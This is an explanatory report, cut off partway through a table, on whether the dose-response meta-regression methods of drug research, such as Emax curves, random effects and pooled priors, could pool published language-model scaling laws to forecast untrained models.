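# Dose-response meta-regression of published AI scaling studies

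## What does it mean to pool scaling curves as if they were dose-response curves?

Dose-response meta-regression is a family of statistical methods for combining experiments in which different groups received different amounts of the same thing. Drug developers use it to estimate how the effect of a medicine changes with its dose, and to predict effects that no trial has measured. Research on large language models produces similar curves. A laboratory trains models of several sizes, measures how well each performs, and fits a formula that links performance to the scale of training. Many laboratories have published such formulas, and the formulas conflict. Dose-response meta-regression might be able to combine them, and the combined curve might predict the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet.

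### A dose-response curve

Tirzepatide is a weekly injection for obesity. In the SURMOUNT-1 trial, researchers randomly assigned 2,539 adults without diabetes to four groups, or arms, each receiving a different dose. One arm of 643 people received a placebo injection, and the other three, with about 630 people each, received 5, 10 or 15 mg of the drug. The review *Novel Dual Incretin Receptor Agonists in the Spectrum of Metabolic Diseases* reports that after 72 weeks, average weight loss was 3.1% on placebo, 15.0% on 5 mg, 19.5% on 10 mg and 20.9% on 15 mg.

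Subtracting the placebo result leaves the effect of the drug itself, which is 11.9 percentage points at 5 mg, 16.4 at 10 mg and 17.8 at 15 mg. The second 5 mg therefore adds 4.5 points, and the third adds only 1.4. A smooth curve through the three results is a dose-response curve, and pharmacologists usually fit a formula that levels off at some maximum effect. They can then use the curve to estimate the effect of 12.5 mg, a dose the trial didn't test.

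The subtraction is legitimate because participants were randomly assigned to doses, so the arms differed systematically only in dose. The placebo arm went through the same 72 weeks of visits and weighing, so any effect of those on body weight cancels out. *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* explains that this is why the placebo group is the usual reference point.

The curve still depends on who takes the drug. *Efficacy and Safety of Tirzepatide in Japanese Participants With Obesity* reports the same trial's results for its Japanese participants, whose effects over placebo were 11.7, 22.1 and 21.8 points. The effect at 5 mg is almost identical to the whole trial's, but the curve then climbs higher and flattens after 10 mg. Each arm's average has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so some of this difference may be noise, but probably not all of it, because the 95% confidence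 interval for the 10 mg effect is 17.4 to 26.8, which excludes the whole trial's 16.4.

### A scaling law

The most widely used scaling law for language models comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who introduced it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text it did not see in training, and lower is better. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data; Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the unpredictability of natural text. The term A/N^α is the penalty for finite model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite data. The exponents α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks with scale, and the coefficients A and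 B set its starting size.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These values give a loss for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) records. The size term is 482.01 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.3478, or 0.0815. The data term comes to 0.0752 in the same way. So

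L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974.

Doubling both the parameters (N) and the tokens (D) lowers the loss by 0.034, to 1.940. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, is roughly 6 × N × D, so this improvement takes four times the compute, a diminishing return like that from the last 5 mg of tirzepatide.

Hoffmann and colleagues' original parameter values, however, give 1.921 for the same model. Two fits to largely the same data therefore differ by 0.053, which is more than the effect of quadrupling the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that had stopped too early. A meta-regression that pools published scaling laws will include fitting errors like this one.

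The response can be loss or a benchmark score, which is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right. Scores are closer to what people want to know about a model, but they cannot exceed 100%, so their curves need a different formula.

### What corresponds to what

The analogy between the two fields runs as follows.

| Drug research | Scaling research | Where the match is loose |
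|---|---|---|
| Dose | Training compute | The same compute can go into a larger model or into more data |
| Response | Loss or benchmark score | Scores have a ceiling |
| Arm | One trained model | An arm averages hundreds of people; a model is a single run |
| Trial | Scaling study | Studies differ in how they fit curves as well as in what they trained |
| Drug | Model family (same architecture and training data) | A drug is one fixed molecule |
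| Patient population | Evaluation set | One model can take many tests |
| Placebo arm | None | |
| Randomization | None | |

The first row matters because compute alone does not determine the response. Suppose a laboratory spends Chinchilla's compute on a model four times as large, with a quarter of the tokens. The refitted formula then gives a loss of 1.992 instead of 1.974. That model would have 1.25 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that earlier flagship models such as GPT-3 also had only one or two. A forecaster who wants to use compute as a single dose therefore has to assume a rule for dividing it between parameters and tokens.

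Having a single run at each model size, where a trial would have an arm of many patients, also makes pooling harder. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) reports that retraining the same architecture from a different random start can change the results by up to 3.5%. On a loss of 1.974, that would be 0.07, about twice the gain from quadrupling compute. The variation may be smaller than this maximum, but a published curve with one run at each size gives no way to estimate it.

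Scaling studies also have no placebo. A drug trial measures the response at dose zero, and *Model‐Based Network Meta‐Analysis* (Mawdsley, Bennetts and colleagues, 2016) builds on that measurement by letting the control response differ freely from trial to trial and modeling only the differences from it. The scaling formula has no value at zero, because both penalty terms grow without limit as N and D shrink. Its fixed point is the irreducible loss, which it approaches as N and D grow and which nobody can observe. So when one laboratory's test text is easier than another's, there is no control response to subtract, and the difference ends up in the fitted parameters. If every laboratory trained and tested the same small model, its loss would partly serve as a control response.

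The lack of randomization does little harm within a single scaling study, because the experimenters choose the model sizes and hold the rest of the recipe as constant as they can. It matters more in comparisons between studies. Compute is not randomly assigned to laboratories, and a laboratory that can afford the largest runs may well have better data and engineers. A curve fitted across laboratories would attribute the effects of all these advantages to compute. There is some evidence that such differences are large. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that who had submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with about 4% for its architecture. The paper also warns that many entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the leaderboard contains far fewer independent arms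 than entries.

### Pooling curves that differ

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies. The simplest version assumes that every study measures the same true effect and that results differ only because of sampling error. The tirzepatide figures suggest why this is often wrong. A random-effects analysis instead treats each study's true effect as a draw from a common distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution, τ, measures heterogeneity, the variation that would remain even if every study were enormous. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* (Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) explains that about two thirds of true effects lie within one τ of the mean, and about 95% within two.

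Estimating τ takes a lot of studies. In one meta-analysis, 14 studies compared people with eating disorders and healthy people on a timed task. The average difference was 0.36 standard deviations and the estimate of τ was 0.15, but the confidence interval for τ ran from 0 to 0.49. The results were therefore compatible with no variation in the true difference between studies, and also with variation larger than the average difference. Scaling research doesn't have much more data to pool. Choshen and colleagues assembled what they describe as the largest public dataset on scaling across model families, and it covers just over 40 families.

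Meta-regression also tries to explain the differences by features of the studies, called covariates. An obvious candidate in the scaling literature is the quality of the training text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists estimates of the exponent that governs how fast the best model size grows with compute. Three of them come from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which used one method on three bodies of training text and obtained 0.450, 0.524 and 0.578. DeepSeek's researchers attributed such differences to the quality of the text. If someone could put a number on quality, a meta-regression could estimate how the exponent changes with it.

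Drug developers use model-based meta-analysis to fit an explicit dose-response curve to arms from many trials at once. Traditional meta-analyses look for similar trials, but *Applications of Model-Based Meta-Analysis in Drug Development* (Chan, Peskov and Song, 2022) points out that some variety is useful in a model-based one, because covariates can only explain differences that are present in the data. Prediction is an explicit aim, and *Current State‐of‐the‐Art and Future Advancements of Model‐Based Meta‐Analysis* (Chan, Simeoni and colleagues, 2026) describes using the fitted model to simulate scenarios that nobody has observed. It also cites a survey in which 56% of 18 drug companies reported routinely using the method to choose doses and schedules.

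A forecaster who uses such a model needs to distinguish confidence intervals from prediction intervals. A confidence interval shows how precisely the analysis has estimated the average. A prediction interval is meant to contain the result of a new case, so it has to include heterogeneity as well. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with 22 studies of exercise programmes for people with heart failure. On a questionnaire where lower scores mean a better quality of life, the programmes changed the average score by −7.39 points (95% confidence interval −10.30 to −4.47). The average benefit is hardly in doubt, but the 95% prediction interval runs from −19.95 to 5.18, so in a new setting the programme might help a great deal or do slight harm. More studies would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, but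 they could not make the prediction interval narrower than the real variation between settings.

A new frontier model, one of the most capable at its release, is a new case, so the prediction interval is the relevant one. It is usually also a new dose. Drug researchers try to stay within the doses they have data for. *Comparative effects and dose–response relationships of exercise for finger dexterity*, a pooled analysis of exercise in Parkinson's disease, allows only limited extrapolation beyond its highest modelled dose, and none beyond the doses used in trials. A forecast for a model larger than any before it has to go beyond the observed doses. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions became markedly worse as the compute gap widened between the models used to fit it and the models being predicted.

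### Four levels of sharing

Pooling works only if the curves have something in common, which this report calls the shared-curve assumption. The assumption has four levels, which differ greatly in how much a forecaster could do with them.

At level 1, the families share only a functional form. Each follows L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, but with its own values for the five parameters. The forecaster therefore learns only which formula to fit from earlier studies. To predict the loss of a large model in a new family, the forecaster needs results from at least five smaller models in that family, and in practice more, because runs are noisy.

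At level 2, the families also share their exponents (or, for benchmark scores, the slope of the score against the logarithm of compute). The forecaster then knows in advance the relative effect of a given increase in scale. If α is one third everywhere, doubling the number of parameters removes about 21% of the size penalty in any family. Only E, A and B remain to be measured, so a few small runs might be enough. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues for roughly this picture, with exponents that follow from generic features of current language models and coefficients that depend on data and architecture. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

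The closest thing to a direct meta-analytic test comes from outside language modelling. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, had 127 graduate students fit curves for six older types of model, such as random forests, on 18 datasets, with the number of training examples as the dose. For five of the six types, using one exponent for all datasets instead of a separate one for each lowered R², the share of variation explained, by at most 0.011. But separate exponents did better every time in a formal comparison that penalizes extra parameters. Ding concludes that a shared exponent is a useful approximation but that the true exponents differ. The approximation may be good enough for forecasting within the range of the data, but small errors in an exponent compound far outside that range.

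Level 3 adds the coefficients and the irreducible loss, so all families lie on one curve. A forecaster can then predict a planned model's loss from its parameter and token counts, without training anything. This is a very strong claim, because it implies that any two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, reach the same loss on the same text, whatever the quality of their training data. A weaker variant reuses only some of the curve's parameters. Choshen and colleagues took A and α from an earlier study and estimated the rest from the new family, in some cases from a single training run.

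Level 4 lets the parameters differ between families but treats them as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance tells the families apart, so a statistician can treat their parameters as draws from one distribution. Mawdsley and colleagues did this for seven migraine drugs of the same class. The trials covered too narrow a range of doses to pin down each drug's curve separately, so each drug's estimate drew on data from the others. A forecaster could do the same for a new model family, starting from the average curve with a wide prediction interval and narrowing it as the first small runs come in. As an invented example, suppose α averages 0.35 across families with a τ of 0.03. Then about 95% of families have an α between 0.29 and 0.41, and a tenfold increase in parameters removes between 49% and 61% of the size penalty. If τ were zero, all families would share one exponent, while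 a very large τ would make the other families useless for predicting a new one.

Exchangeability is hard to justify for frontier models because a forecaster knows beforehand that the next one will be unusually large and new, and that its makers have probably changed the recipe. The standard remedy is to include such features as covariates and assume exchangeability only for the variation they don't explain. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) offers one possible covariate, a measure of how much information a transformation of the data preserves, and uses it to recover data-scaling exponents in new domains to within 3%. It is unclear whether anything similar would work for a commercial model with undisclosed training data.

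As of December 2026, we found no study that applies the full pharmacological method to published scaling fits, with an explicit curve, random effects, covariates and prediction intervals. Four studies come closest. Ding pooled scaling exponents. Hardy and colleagues ran a regression on leaderboard data in which the effect of model size varies with architecture and contributor. Choshen and colleagues borrowed scaling-law parameters from one model family for use in another, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built a single scaling law from about 100 public models.

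## How do drug researchers pool dose-response curves, and when does it work?

The method is easiest to follow in Mawdsley and colleagues' analysis of triptans, a class of migraine drugs. They used model-based network meta-analysis, which combines model-based meta-analysis with network meta-analysis. Network meta-analysis compares two treatments that no trial has compared directly, using trials that compared each with a third treatment, often placebo.

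### The Emax curve

Pharmacologists most often use the Emax model, whose name is short for maximum effect:

f(x) = Emax × x / (ED50 + x)

Here x is the dose and f(x) is the effect over placebo. Emax is the effect the drug would approach at unlimited doses, and ED50 is the dose that gives half that effect. For example, a curve through the tirzepatide effects at 5 mg (11.9 points) and 15 mg (17.8 points) has an Emax of 23.7 points and an ED50 of 4.9 mg. It gives 15.8 points at 10 mg, where the trial found 16.4, and 17.0 points at the untested dose of 12.5 mg.

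The Emax formula can be derived from how drugs bind to receptors. Many drugs work this way, and the body has a limited number of receptors. At equilibrium, drug molecules bind to free receptors as fast as they leave occupied ones. The binding rate is proportional to the dose times the number of free receptors, and the leaving rate is proportional to the number of occupied receptors. Setting the two rates equal gives an occupied share of x / (K + x), where x is the dose and K is a constant for the drug. If the response is proportional to the occupied share, the result is an Emax curve with ED50 = K. *Fit for Purpose Integrated Review*, an assessment of a Pfizer pooling method by the US drug regulator, the FDA, traces the model to this reasoning.

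Real curves can be steeper or shallower than this, so pharmacologists often add a third parameter, the Hill exponent λ, replacing x with x^λ and ED50 with ED50^λ. Going from 10% to 90% of the maximum effect takes an 81-fold increase in dose when λ = 1 and a ninefold increase when λ = 2.

### From arms to relative effects

The outcome in the triptan trials was whether a patient was free of headache after two hours. Mawdsley and colleagues model the log-odds of this outcome, the logarithm of the ratio of patients who recover to patients who don't. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding effects together can't produce a recovery rate above 100%.

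Each trial gets its own baseline, the log-odds in its first arm, which is usually placebo. The baseline is a nuisance parameter: the model has to estimate it, but nobody is interested in the answer. Every other arm equals the baseline plus a relative effect. For arm k of trial i,

log-odds = μ_i + δ_ik

δ_ik ~ Normal( f(dose and drug in arm k) − f(dose and drug in arm 1), τ² )

The expected relative effect is the difference in height between two points on dose-response curves. If the first arm received placebo, its effect is zero, and the trial measures the height of one curve at the dose tested. A trial of two doses of the same drug measures the difference between two points on that drug's curve, and a trial of two different drugs measures the difference between the two drugs' curves at the doses tested. All of these trials can go into one analysis, including those without a placebo arm.

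The term τ² allows for heterogeneity between trials that compare the same doses of the same drugs. Mawdsley and colleagues first tried to let Emax and ED50 themselves vary from trial to trial, but they could not estimate so many quantities from the data. The simpler version, with a constant τ, assumes that results vary between trials as much at small doses as at large ones. If trials differ in their Emax, this variation grows with the dose, and the model's prediction intervals at high doses will be too narrow.

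The model also needs a rule that connects the drugs. Mawdsley and colleagues treat them as exchangeable, assuming that the seven Emax values come from one normal distribution and the logarithms of the ED50 values come from another. The estimated curve for a drug with few tested doses then lies partway between its own data and the class average.

Some analysts also treat the baselines as draws from a common distribution. Mawdsley and colleagues advise against this because it lets placebo patients from other trials influence the comparison between a randomized trial's treated patients and its own placebo patients, which can bias the estimated effects. They knew of no research on how large this bias is in curved models.

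The result is a set of effects relative to placebo. To predict how many patients will recover, the analyst must add a placebo response, which Mawdsley and colleagues estimate in a separate analysis of the placebo arms. The analyst can use the average placebo response to predict the outcome of a typical trial, or draw from the whole distribution of placebo responses to get a prediction interval for a new trial. A forecaster of language models faces the same choice, because a pooled curve of improvements does not give the starting level of a new model family.

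### Arms that share a placebo group

When a trial compares several doses with the same placebo group, the estimated effects are correlated. If the placebo patients do two points worse by chance, the effect of every dose looks two points too large.

*Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* uses a trial of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, as an example. The trial gave 85 people placebo and gave three other groups, of about 90 people each, 2, 5 or 10 mg of the drug a day. Symptoms improved by 2.9, 5.3 and 6.0 points more than on placebo. Each of these differences has a variance of about 7.6. Because they all share the same placebo group, any two have a covariance of 3.94, the variance of the placebo average, and so a correlation of about 0.5.

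Ignoring this correlation makes the height of the curve look too certain and its shape too uncertain. The average effect of the three doses has a standard error of 2.3 points, but an analyst who treats the differences as independent gets 1.6 and is overconfident that the drug works. The comparison between the 2 mg and 5 mg doses has a standard error of 2.7, but the same analyst gets 3.9. Greenland and Longnecker published a remedy in 1992 for studies that report relative risks. They reconstruct the covariances from published summary figures, then fit the trend by generalized least squares, a form of regression that accounts for correlated errors.

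Mawdsley and colleagues model the arms directly, which deals with the sampling part of the problem because the placebo result enters the model only once. The random effects of arms in the same trial are still correlated, and their model adjusts for that. Scaling studies probably have similarly correlated errors. For example, if a laboratory's test text is unusually easy, all its models will have low losses.

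### Fitting in one stage or two

An analyst can pool curves in one stage or two. In a two-stage analysis, the analyst first fits a curve to each trial, then averages the fitted parameters across trials, giving more weight to precise estimates and allowing for heterogeneity. *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* uses this method on five aripiprazole trials. The pooled curve peaks at 19 mg a day, with an improvement of 10.4 points (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 13.3), and about 10 mg a day produces 80% of that improvement.

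The first stage needs enough doses in every trial. An Emax curve with a Hill exponent requires at least three doses besides placebo, so using one would exclude trials with only two. The aripiprazole analysis avoids this by using a spline, a flexible curve made of joined polynomial pieces, which here needs only two parameters. Unlike an Emax curve, a spline can also bend downwards. But it has no pharmacological justification, so it offers little guidance beyond the tested doses.

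A one-stage analysis fits a single model to the arms of all trials at once, as Mawdsley and colleagues did. A trial with a single dose can then contribute, because other trials supply the rest of the curve. *Goodness of fit tools for dose–response meta‐analysis of binary outcomes* reports that one-stage and two-stage analyses are always equivalent for fixed-effects models that are linear in their parameters. The Emax model is not linear in ED50, so this result doesn't cover it. *Methods for meta-analysis of pharmacodynamic dose–response data* (Langford, Aronson and colleagues, 2016) compared four ways of fitting the Emax model to trials of the diabetes drug alogliptin and to simulated data. The best estimates were broadly similar, but the most appropriate confidence intervals came from a one-stage method that models the differences between doses.

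For scaling laws, the choice may depend on what laboratories publish. A meta-analyst who has only the fitted exponents can carry out only the second stage, and has to trust each laboratory's fit. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the Chinchilla fit had stopped too early, which is a reason to prefer data from the individual training runs.

### Seven triptans

Mawdsley and colleagues analyzed 70 randomized trials of seven triptans and placebo, with 182 arms. They expressed each dose as a multiple of the drug's common dose, which makes drugs of different strengths comparable.

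They then fitted several models. The "lumped" model treats all doses of a drug as equally effective. The "split" model treats every dose of every drug as a separate treatment, with no curve to connect them. The other models assume that the effect changes with dose along a straight line or an Emax curve. The table compares the models by the deviance information criterion (DIC), which adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of misfit. A lower DIC is better, and Mawdsley and colleagues regard a difference of three or more as meaningful.

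| Model | DIC | τ (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through zero | 337.7 | 0.56 |
| Lumped | 330.5 | 0.37 |
| Emax, each drug separate | 327.7 | 0.29 |
| Emax, only maximum effects exchangeable | 327.5 | 0.29 |
| Split | 325.2 | 0.27 |
| Emax, only ED50s exchangeable | 321.8 | 0.25 |
| Straight line with a jump at zero | 321.0 | 0.27 |
| Emax, both exchangeable | 318.7 | 0.24 |

Dose clearly matters, since lumping the doses together increases the apparent disagreement between trials. However, fitting a separate Emax curve for each of the seven drugs does slightly worse than using no curve, because the data can't support that many separate curves. The curve becomes useful when the model shares information across drugs. Making both curve parameters exchangeable lowers the DIC by 9.0, entirely because the model uses about ten fewer effective parameters. Its misfit hardly changes (191.9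 instead of 190.8).

The pooled class average has an Emax of 2.11 on the log-odds scale and an ED50 of 0.68 common doses. If 10% of patients recover within two hours on placebo, the average curve implies that 28% recover on the common dose and 35% on twice that dose, with a ceiling of 48%. The spread between drugs is much harder to estimate. The standard deviation of Emax across the class was 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 1.41, so the seven drugs may have almost the same maximum effect or very different ones. When Mawdsley and colleagues made only Emax exchangeable, they could not estimate this standard deviation reliably.

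The second-best model in the table is a straight line with a jump at zero, which makes little pharmacological sense because it implies that even the tiniest dose has a substantial effect. Yet its DIC is only 2.3 above that of the best Emax model, less than the threshold for a meaningful difference. Within the tested doses, the two models fit the data almost equally well. At much higher doses, the straight line keeps rising while the Emax curve levels off, and the reason for trusting the Emax curve there is the receptor mechanism.

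Mawdsley and colleagues also checked whether direct and indirect comparisons agree. For instance, sumatriptan and eletriptan can be compared directly, in trials that tested both, or indirectly, through their separate trials against placebo. For the check, they fitted a model that estimates each comparison from direct evidence alone, without a dose-response curve. In that model τ fell to 0.22, from 0.24 in the best Emax model. They took this as evidence of inconsistency and advised caution about their results. The evidence is fairly weak, because the 95% interval for the lower value runs from 0.10 to 0.34 and the direct-evidence model has by far the worst DIC, at 345.6. Still, whether the direct and indirect comparisons agree remained an open question, despite the apparently good fit.

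Pedder, Dias and colleagues (2021), in *Joining the Dots*, reanalysed the same trials to see how much precision the curve adds. With all doses included, the standard deviations from the ordinary network meta-analysis were a median of 1.13 times as large as those from the curve-based one (range 1.04 to 1.68). The median improvement is roughly what a quarter more data would bring. When they kept only the common dose of each drug, the curve added no precision, because a curve's shape can't be estimated from one dose.

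They also removed trials or placebo arms so that no chain of comparisons connected two drugs, then used the dose-response curves to reconnect them. In 15 of 18 such datasets, the resulting estimates were consistent with those from networks with the removed evidence restored. In the other three, the remaining doses could not support a curve complex enough to fit the true relationship. These results are encouraging, but the curves always connected drugs of one class with the same mechanism, at or near doses that trials had tested.

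### How much do unrelated drugs share?

Triptans are similar drugs, so it isn't surprising that their dose-response curves are similar. New AI model families from different laboratories may be more like drugs for different diseases. Pfizer has studied whether the curves for such drugs have anything in common, because it wanted to use data on past drugs to plan trials of new ones.

Thomas, Roy and colleagues (2014), in *Meta-analyses of clinical dose response*, collected 76 studies of 33 Pfizer compounds, covering most of the company's therapeutic areas except cancer. They concluded that most of the curves look like Emax curves. The median Hill exponent was 1.13, close to the value of 1 that simple receptor binding predicts, and the middle half of the compounds had exponents between 0.85 and 1.61.

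That range is wide. With an exponent of 0.85, going from 10% to 90% of the maximum effect takes a 176-fold increase in dose, while with 1.61 it takes a 15-fold increase. Some of the spread must be estimation error, because each compound's exponent was estimated separately and most compounds had only a few doses. Different exponents are also often hard to tell apart within a trial, because over a limited dose range a curve with an exponent of 0.75 can look almost the same as one with an exponent of 1. Half of the Pfizer compounds had a highest dose no more than 16 times the lowest.

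Averaging ED50 in milligrams across unrelated drugs would be meaningless, because the value depends on each drug's potency. Thomas and colleagues therefore divided each ED50 by the value that developers had predicted before the trials, using laboratory and early clinical data. For 90% of compounds, the estimated ED50 was between 0.14 and 7.4 times the prediction. This regularity is useful, but it reflects the developers' foresight as much as any biology the drugs share. A comparable result for AI would be that laboratories can predict a new model family's coefficients to within some factor before training its large models.

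The size of the effect varied widely, with a lower quartile of 0.53 standard deviations of the outcome and an upper quartile of 1.66. Unrelated drugs thus share the form of their curves and, loosely, their steepness, but the height of each curve has to be estimated from new data. Pfizer's evidence supports a form of level 4 sharing for steepness and for the error in predicted ED50, but no stronger sharing.

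Pfizer later enlarged the collection to 199 compounds (128 small molecules, 61 antibodies and 10 others). Thomas, Wu and Smith, in *Simulation and Analysis Tools for Clinical Dose Response Modeling*, distribute the data from these meta-analyses in a free software package. The larger collection gives a distribution for the Hill exponent and another for the ratio of ED50 to its predicted value. For a new drug, analysts use these as prior distributions, which describe what they believe before seeing any trial of that drug, and then update them with the results of its first trial.

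The priors are wide. The one for the Hill exponent is centred at 1 and puts 90% of new drugs between about 0.4 and 2.4. The one for ED50 puts 90% of new drugs within a factor of about 33 of the prediction, compared with about 7 in the earlier Pfizer data. The ED50 range may be wider because the larger collection includes many compounds from other companies, for which Pfizer sometimes had to infer the prediction from the doses in the trial. Whatever the reason, a forecaster should expect the shared distribution to widen as a collection grows more diverse.

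Pfizer starts from a very wide prior centred on no effect instead of pooling the size of the effect across drugs. Its collection includes only compounds that worked in mid-stage trials, because failed drugs were numerous and poorly documented. A prior based on those compounds would make every new drug look promising. Published scaling laws may be similarly selected if laboratories seldom publish curves that failed to fit.

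### The FDA's four conditions

Pfizer submitted this method to the FDA in April 2021. The agency accepted that it works well for most of the compounds in the collection and judged it fit for purpose under four conditions: the trials of the new drug must be homogeneous, Pfizer's check for misfit must be applicable, the data must be sufficient to determine the model's parameters, and developers must choose a dose using information specific to their study instead of general thresholds.

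The first condition addresses a gap in Pfizer's method, which allows placebo responses to differ between trials of the same drug but assumes that the drug's effect is identical in all of them. The FDA objected that such effects normally vary, for example with patients' age or the length of follow-up. In one of its examples, Pfizer combined a trial that measured the response after six weeks with another that measured it after twelve. The FDA also warned that results could be biased when trials of very different sizes allocate patients to doses in different proportions.

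The misfit check tests whether a drug's highest dose does worse than a lower one, a pattern an Emax curve cannot reproduce. In simulations of small, noisy trials, the check hardly ever detected this pattern. The FDA also suggested that the collection may fit so well because developers dropped compounds with unusual curves before testing them in patients. Pfizer had left out two compounds for which other evidence confirmed an unusual curve.

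The method's performance depends heavily on the pooled priors. At the FDA's request, Pfizer repeated its simulations with priors that contained almost no information. With few doses and noisy results, as is usual in drug development, the method then performed very poorly, even compared with testing each dose against placebo. With the pooled priors, it performed better than the alternatives in most of these settings. Its performance deteriorated most for simulated drugs with unusually steep curves, which the priors treat as improbable. Pooling thus helps most when a new drug has little data and resembles the old ones, but an analyst may have too little data to check that resemblance.

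### Inside and outside the tested doses

The identification condition matters most for forecasting. The FDA was concerned that some trials contain too little information for an Emax model even with the pooled priors, and Pfizer responded with four difficult cases from its collection. The ED50 intervals below are 90% intervals.

| Compound | Doses in the trials | ED50 interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
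|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol injection | Five over an eightfold range, on the rising part of the curve | 25 to 1,183 | 48 |
| Cardiovascular drug | Three over a sixfold range, no placebo | 212 to 24,322 | 115 |
| Dermatitis drug | Two, both on the plateau | 0.4 to 100 | 249 |
| Inhaled lung drug | Two trials, mostly near the plateau | 2.3 to 692 | 301 |

The cholesterol injection is the closest counterpart to a forecast for larger AI models, because its doses covered only the part of the curve that was still rising almost in a straight line. When the dose is far below ED50, the Emax formula is approximately (Emax / ED50) × x, so the data determine the ratio Emax / ED50 but only weakly constrain each parameter. Doubling both parameters leaves the predictions nearly unchanged over the tested doses but nearly doubles them at very high doses.

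The posterior estimates, which combine the prior with the trial, show this pattern. The estimated reduction at the highest tested dose was 138 on the trial's scale, with a 90% interval from 109 to 167. The interval for the maximum possible reduction ran from 159 to 2,955. Pfizer acknowledged that the upper figure was somewhat arbitrary because the prior largely determined it.

Pfizer then simulated 1,000 trials of a drug of this kind whose true ED50 was about five times the highest dose tested. The model estimated effects well within the tested doses. Its 90% intervals contained the true effect 89% to 94% of the time, and its typical error was 13 to 18 units, compared with about 21 for direct comparisons of each dose with placebo. Beyond those doses, the prior pulled the curve towards the average drug, and the model badly underestimated both ED50 and the maximum effect. The typical estimate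 of ED50 was about 60 when the true value was 284, and the typical estimate of the maximum effect was less than half the true one.

Tirzepatide is a smaller example. The earlier curve, with a Hill exponent of 1, has a maximum effect of 23.7 points. If the exponent can vary, a curve with an exponent of about 1.8 passes exactly through all three results and has a maximum effect of 19.3 points. The maximum effects differ by more than 4 points, but at 12.5 mg the two curves differ by only 0.3 points, which would hardly matter to a doctor.

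The cardiovascular drug data had no placebo group. With a very wide prior for the placebo response, the interval for the effect at the highest dose ran from 18 to 56. A modestly informative prior lowered the upper end to 39. Differences between the tested doses hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring for scaling forecasters, who also have no placebo, because measuring the improvement from one model size to another doesn't require a zero point.

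Pfizer replied to the FDA that no analysis can make up for a very poor design, and that its method still recovers the curve within the tested doses and shows the uncertainty beyond them. That defence is reasonable for choosing a dose, because drug developers mostly want to know which of several feasible doses to take into the next trial. They rarely need the response at a hundred times the highest dose they have tried, since side effects usually rule such doses out.

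Pfizer gives the arthritis drug tofacitinib as an example of a successful forecast. Two mid-stage trials had tested total daily doses from 2 to 60 mg. Pfizer used the pooled curve to predict that, after allowing for patients who drop out, the response rate in the large final trials would exceed the placebo rate by 30 percentage points on 10 mg and 36 points on 20 mg. It tested both doses and reported that the predictions were accurate. Regulators approved the 10 mg dose. Pfizer had forecast the results of new trials, but only at doses it had already tested, in patients with the same disease and with the same measure of response.

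A frontier forecast usually extrapolates beyond the tested doses, where it depends more on the pooled distribution and less on the new observations. Pharmacologists have a reason to expect a ceiling, because drugs act through receptors. For language models, the main support for the formula is how well it has fitted past runs, although Liu and Gore's hypothesis about shared exponents would provide something closer to a mechanism if it held up. Benchmark scores do have the advantage of a known upper limit of 100%, whereas a drug's maximum effect has to be estimated.

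### Covariates measured on averages

Covariates are risky in most meta-analyses because the data are summary results, such as the average age of a trial's patients. A relationship between averages across trials may not hold for individual patients, and the error from assuming that it does is called ecological bias.

Suppose three trials of a drug have patients with average ages of 45, 55 and 65 and find effects of 12, 10 and 8 points. A meta-regression would show the effect falling by 2 points per decade of age. But older patients may benefit as much as younger ones within every trial, and the effects may differ only because the trials with older patients ended sooner. In that case, a doctor would be wrong to withhold the drug from a 70-year-old because of the regression. Randomization doesn't prevent this mistake, because the trials randomized patients to doses, not to ages.

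Researchers can solve this problem by obtaining each patient's data and comparing older and younger people within each trial. *Meta‐analysis using individual participant data* describes this as a major advantage of such data, because the comparison avoids ecological bias and has much greater statistical power than a regression on study averages.

A meta-regression of scaling laws runs the same risk if it uses each laboratory's average data quality as a covariate. Laboratories with cleaner text may also tune their training runs better, and the regression would then attribute the effects of both to the text. DeepSeek's comparison of three bodies of text with one fitting method is closer to the within-trial remedy because it varied the text within a single laboratory.

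## What data do published scaling studies offer for pooling?

For each trained model, a pooled analysis needs the dose (parameters, tokens and compute, counted by a stated rule), the response on a named test, the standard error of that response, and any study features that might explain why results differ between studies. Reports of drug trials usually give all of this for each arm, but most scaling papers instead give a fitted formula and a graph.

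*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) checks what 51 scaling papers report. Most study language models, but some cover vision, games or recommendation systems.

| What a pooled analysis needs | What the papers provide | Papers (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | A scaling law with fitted numbers | 45 |
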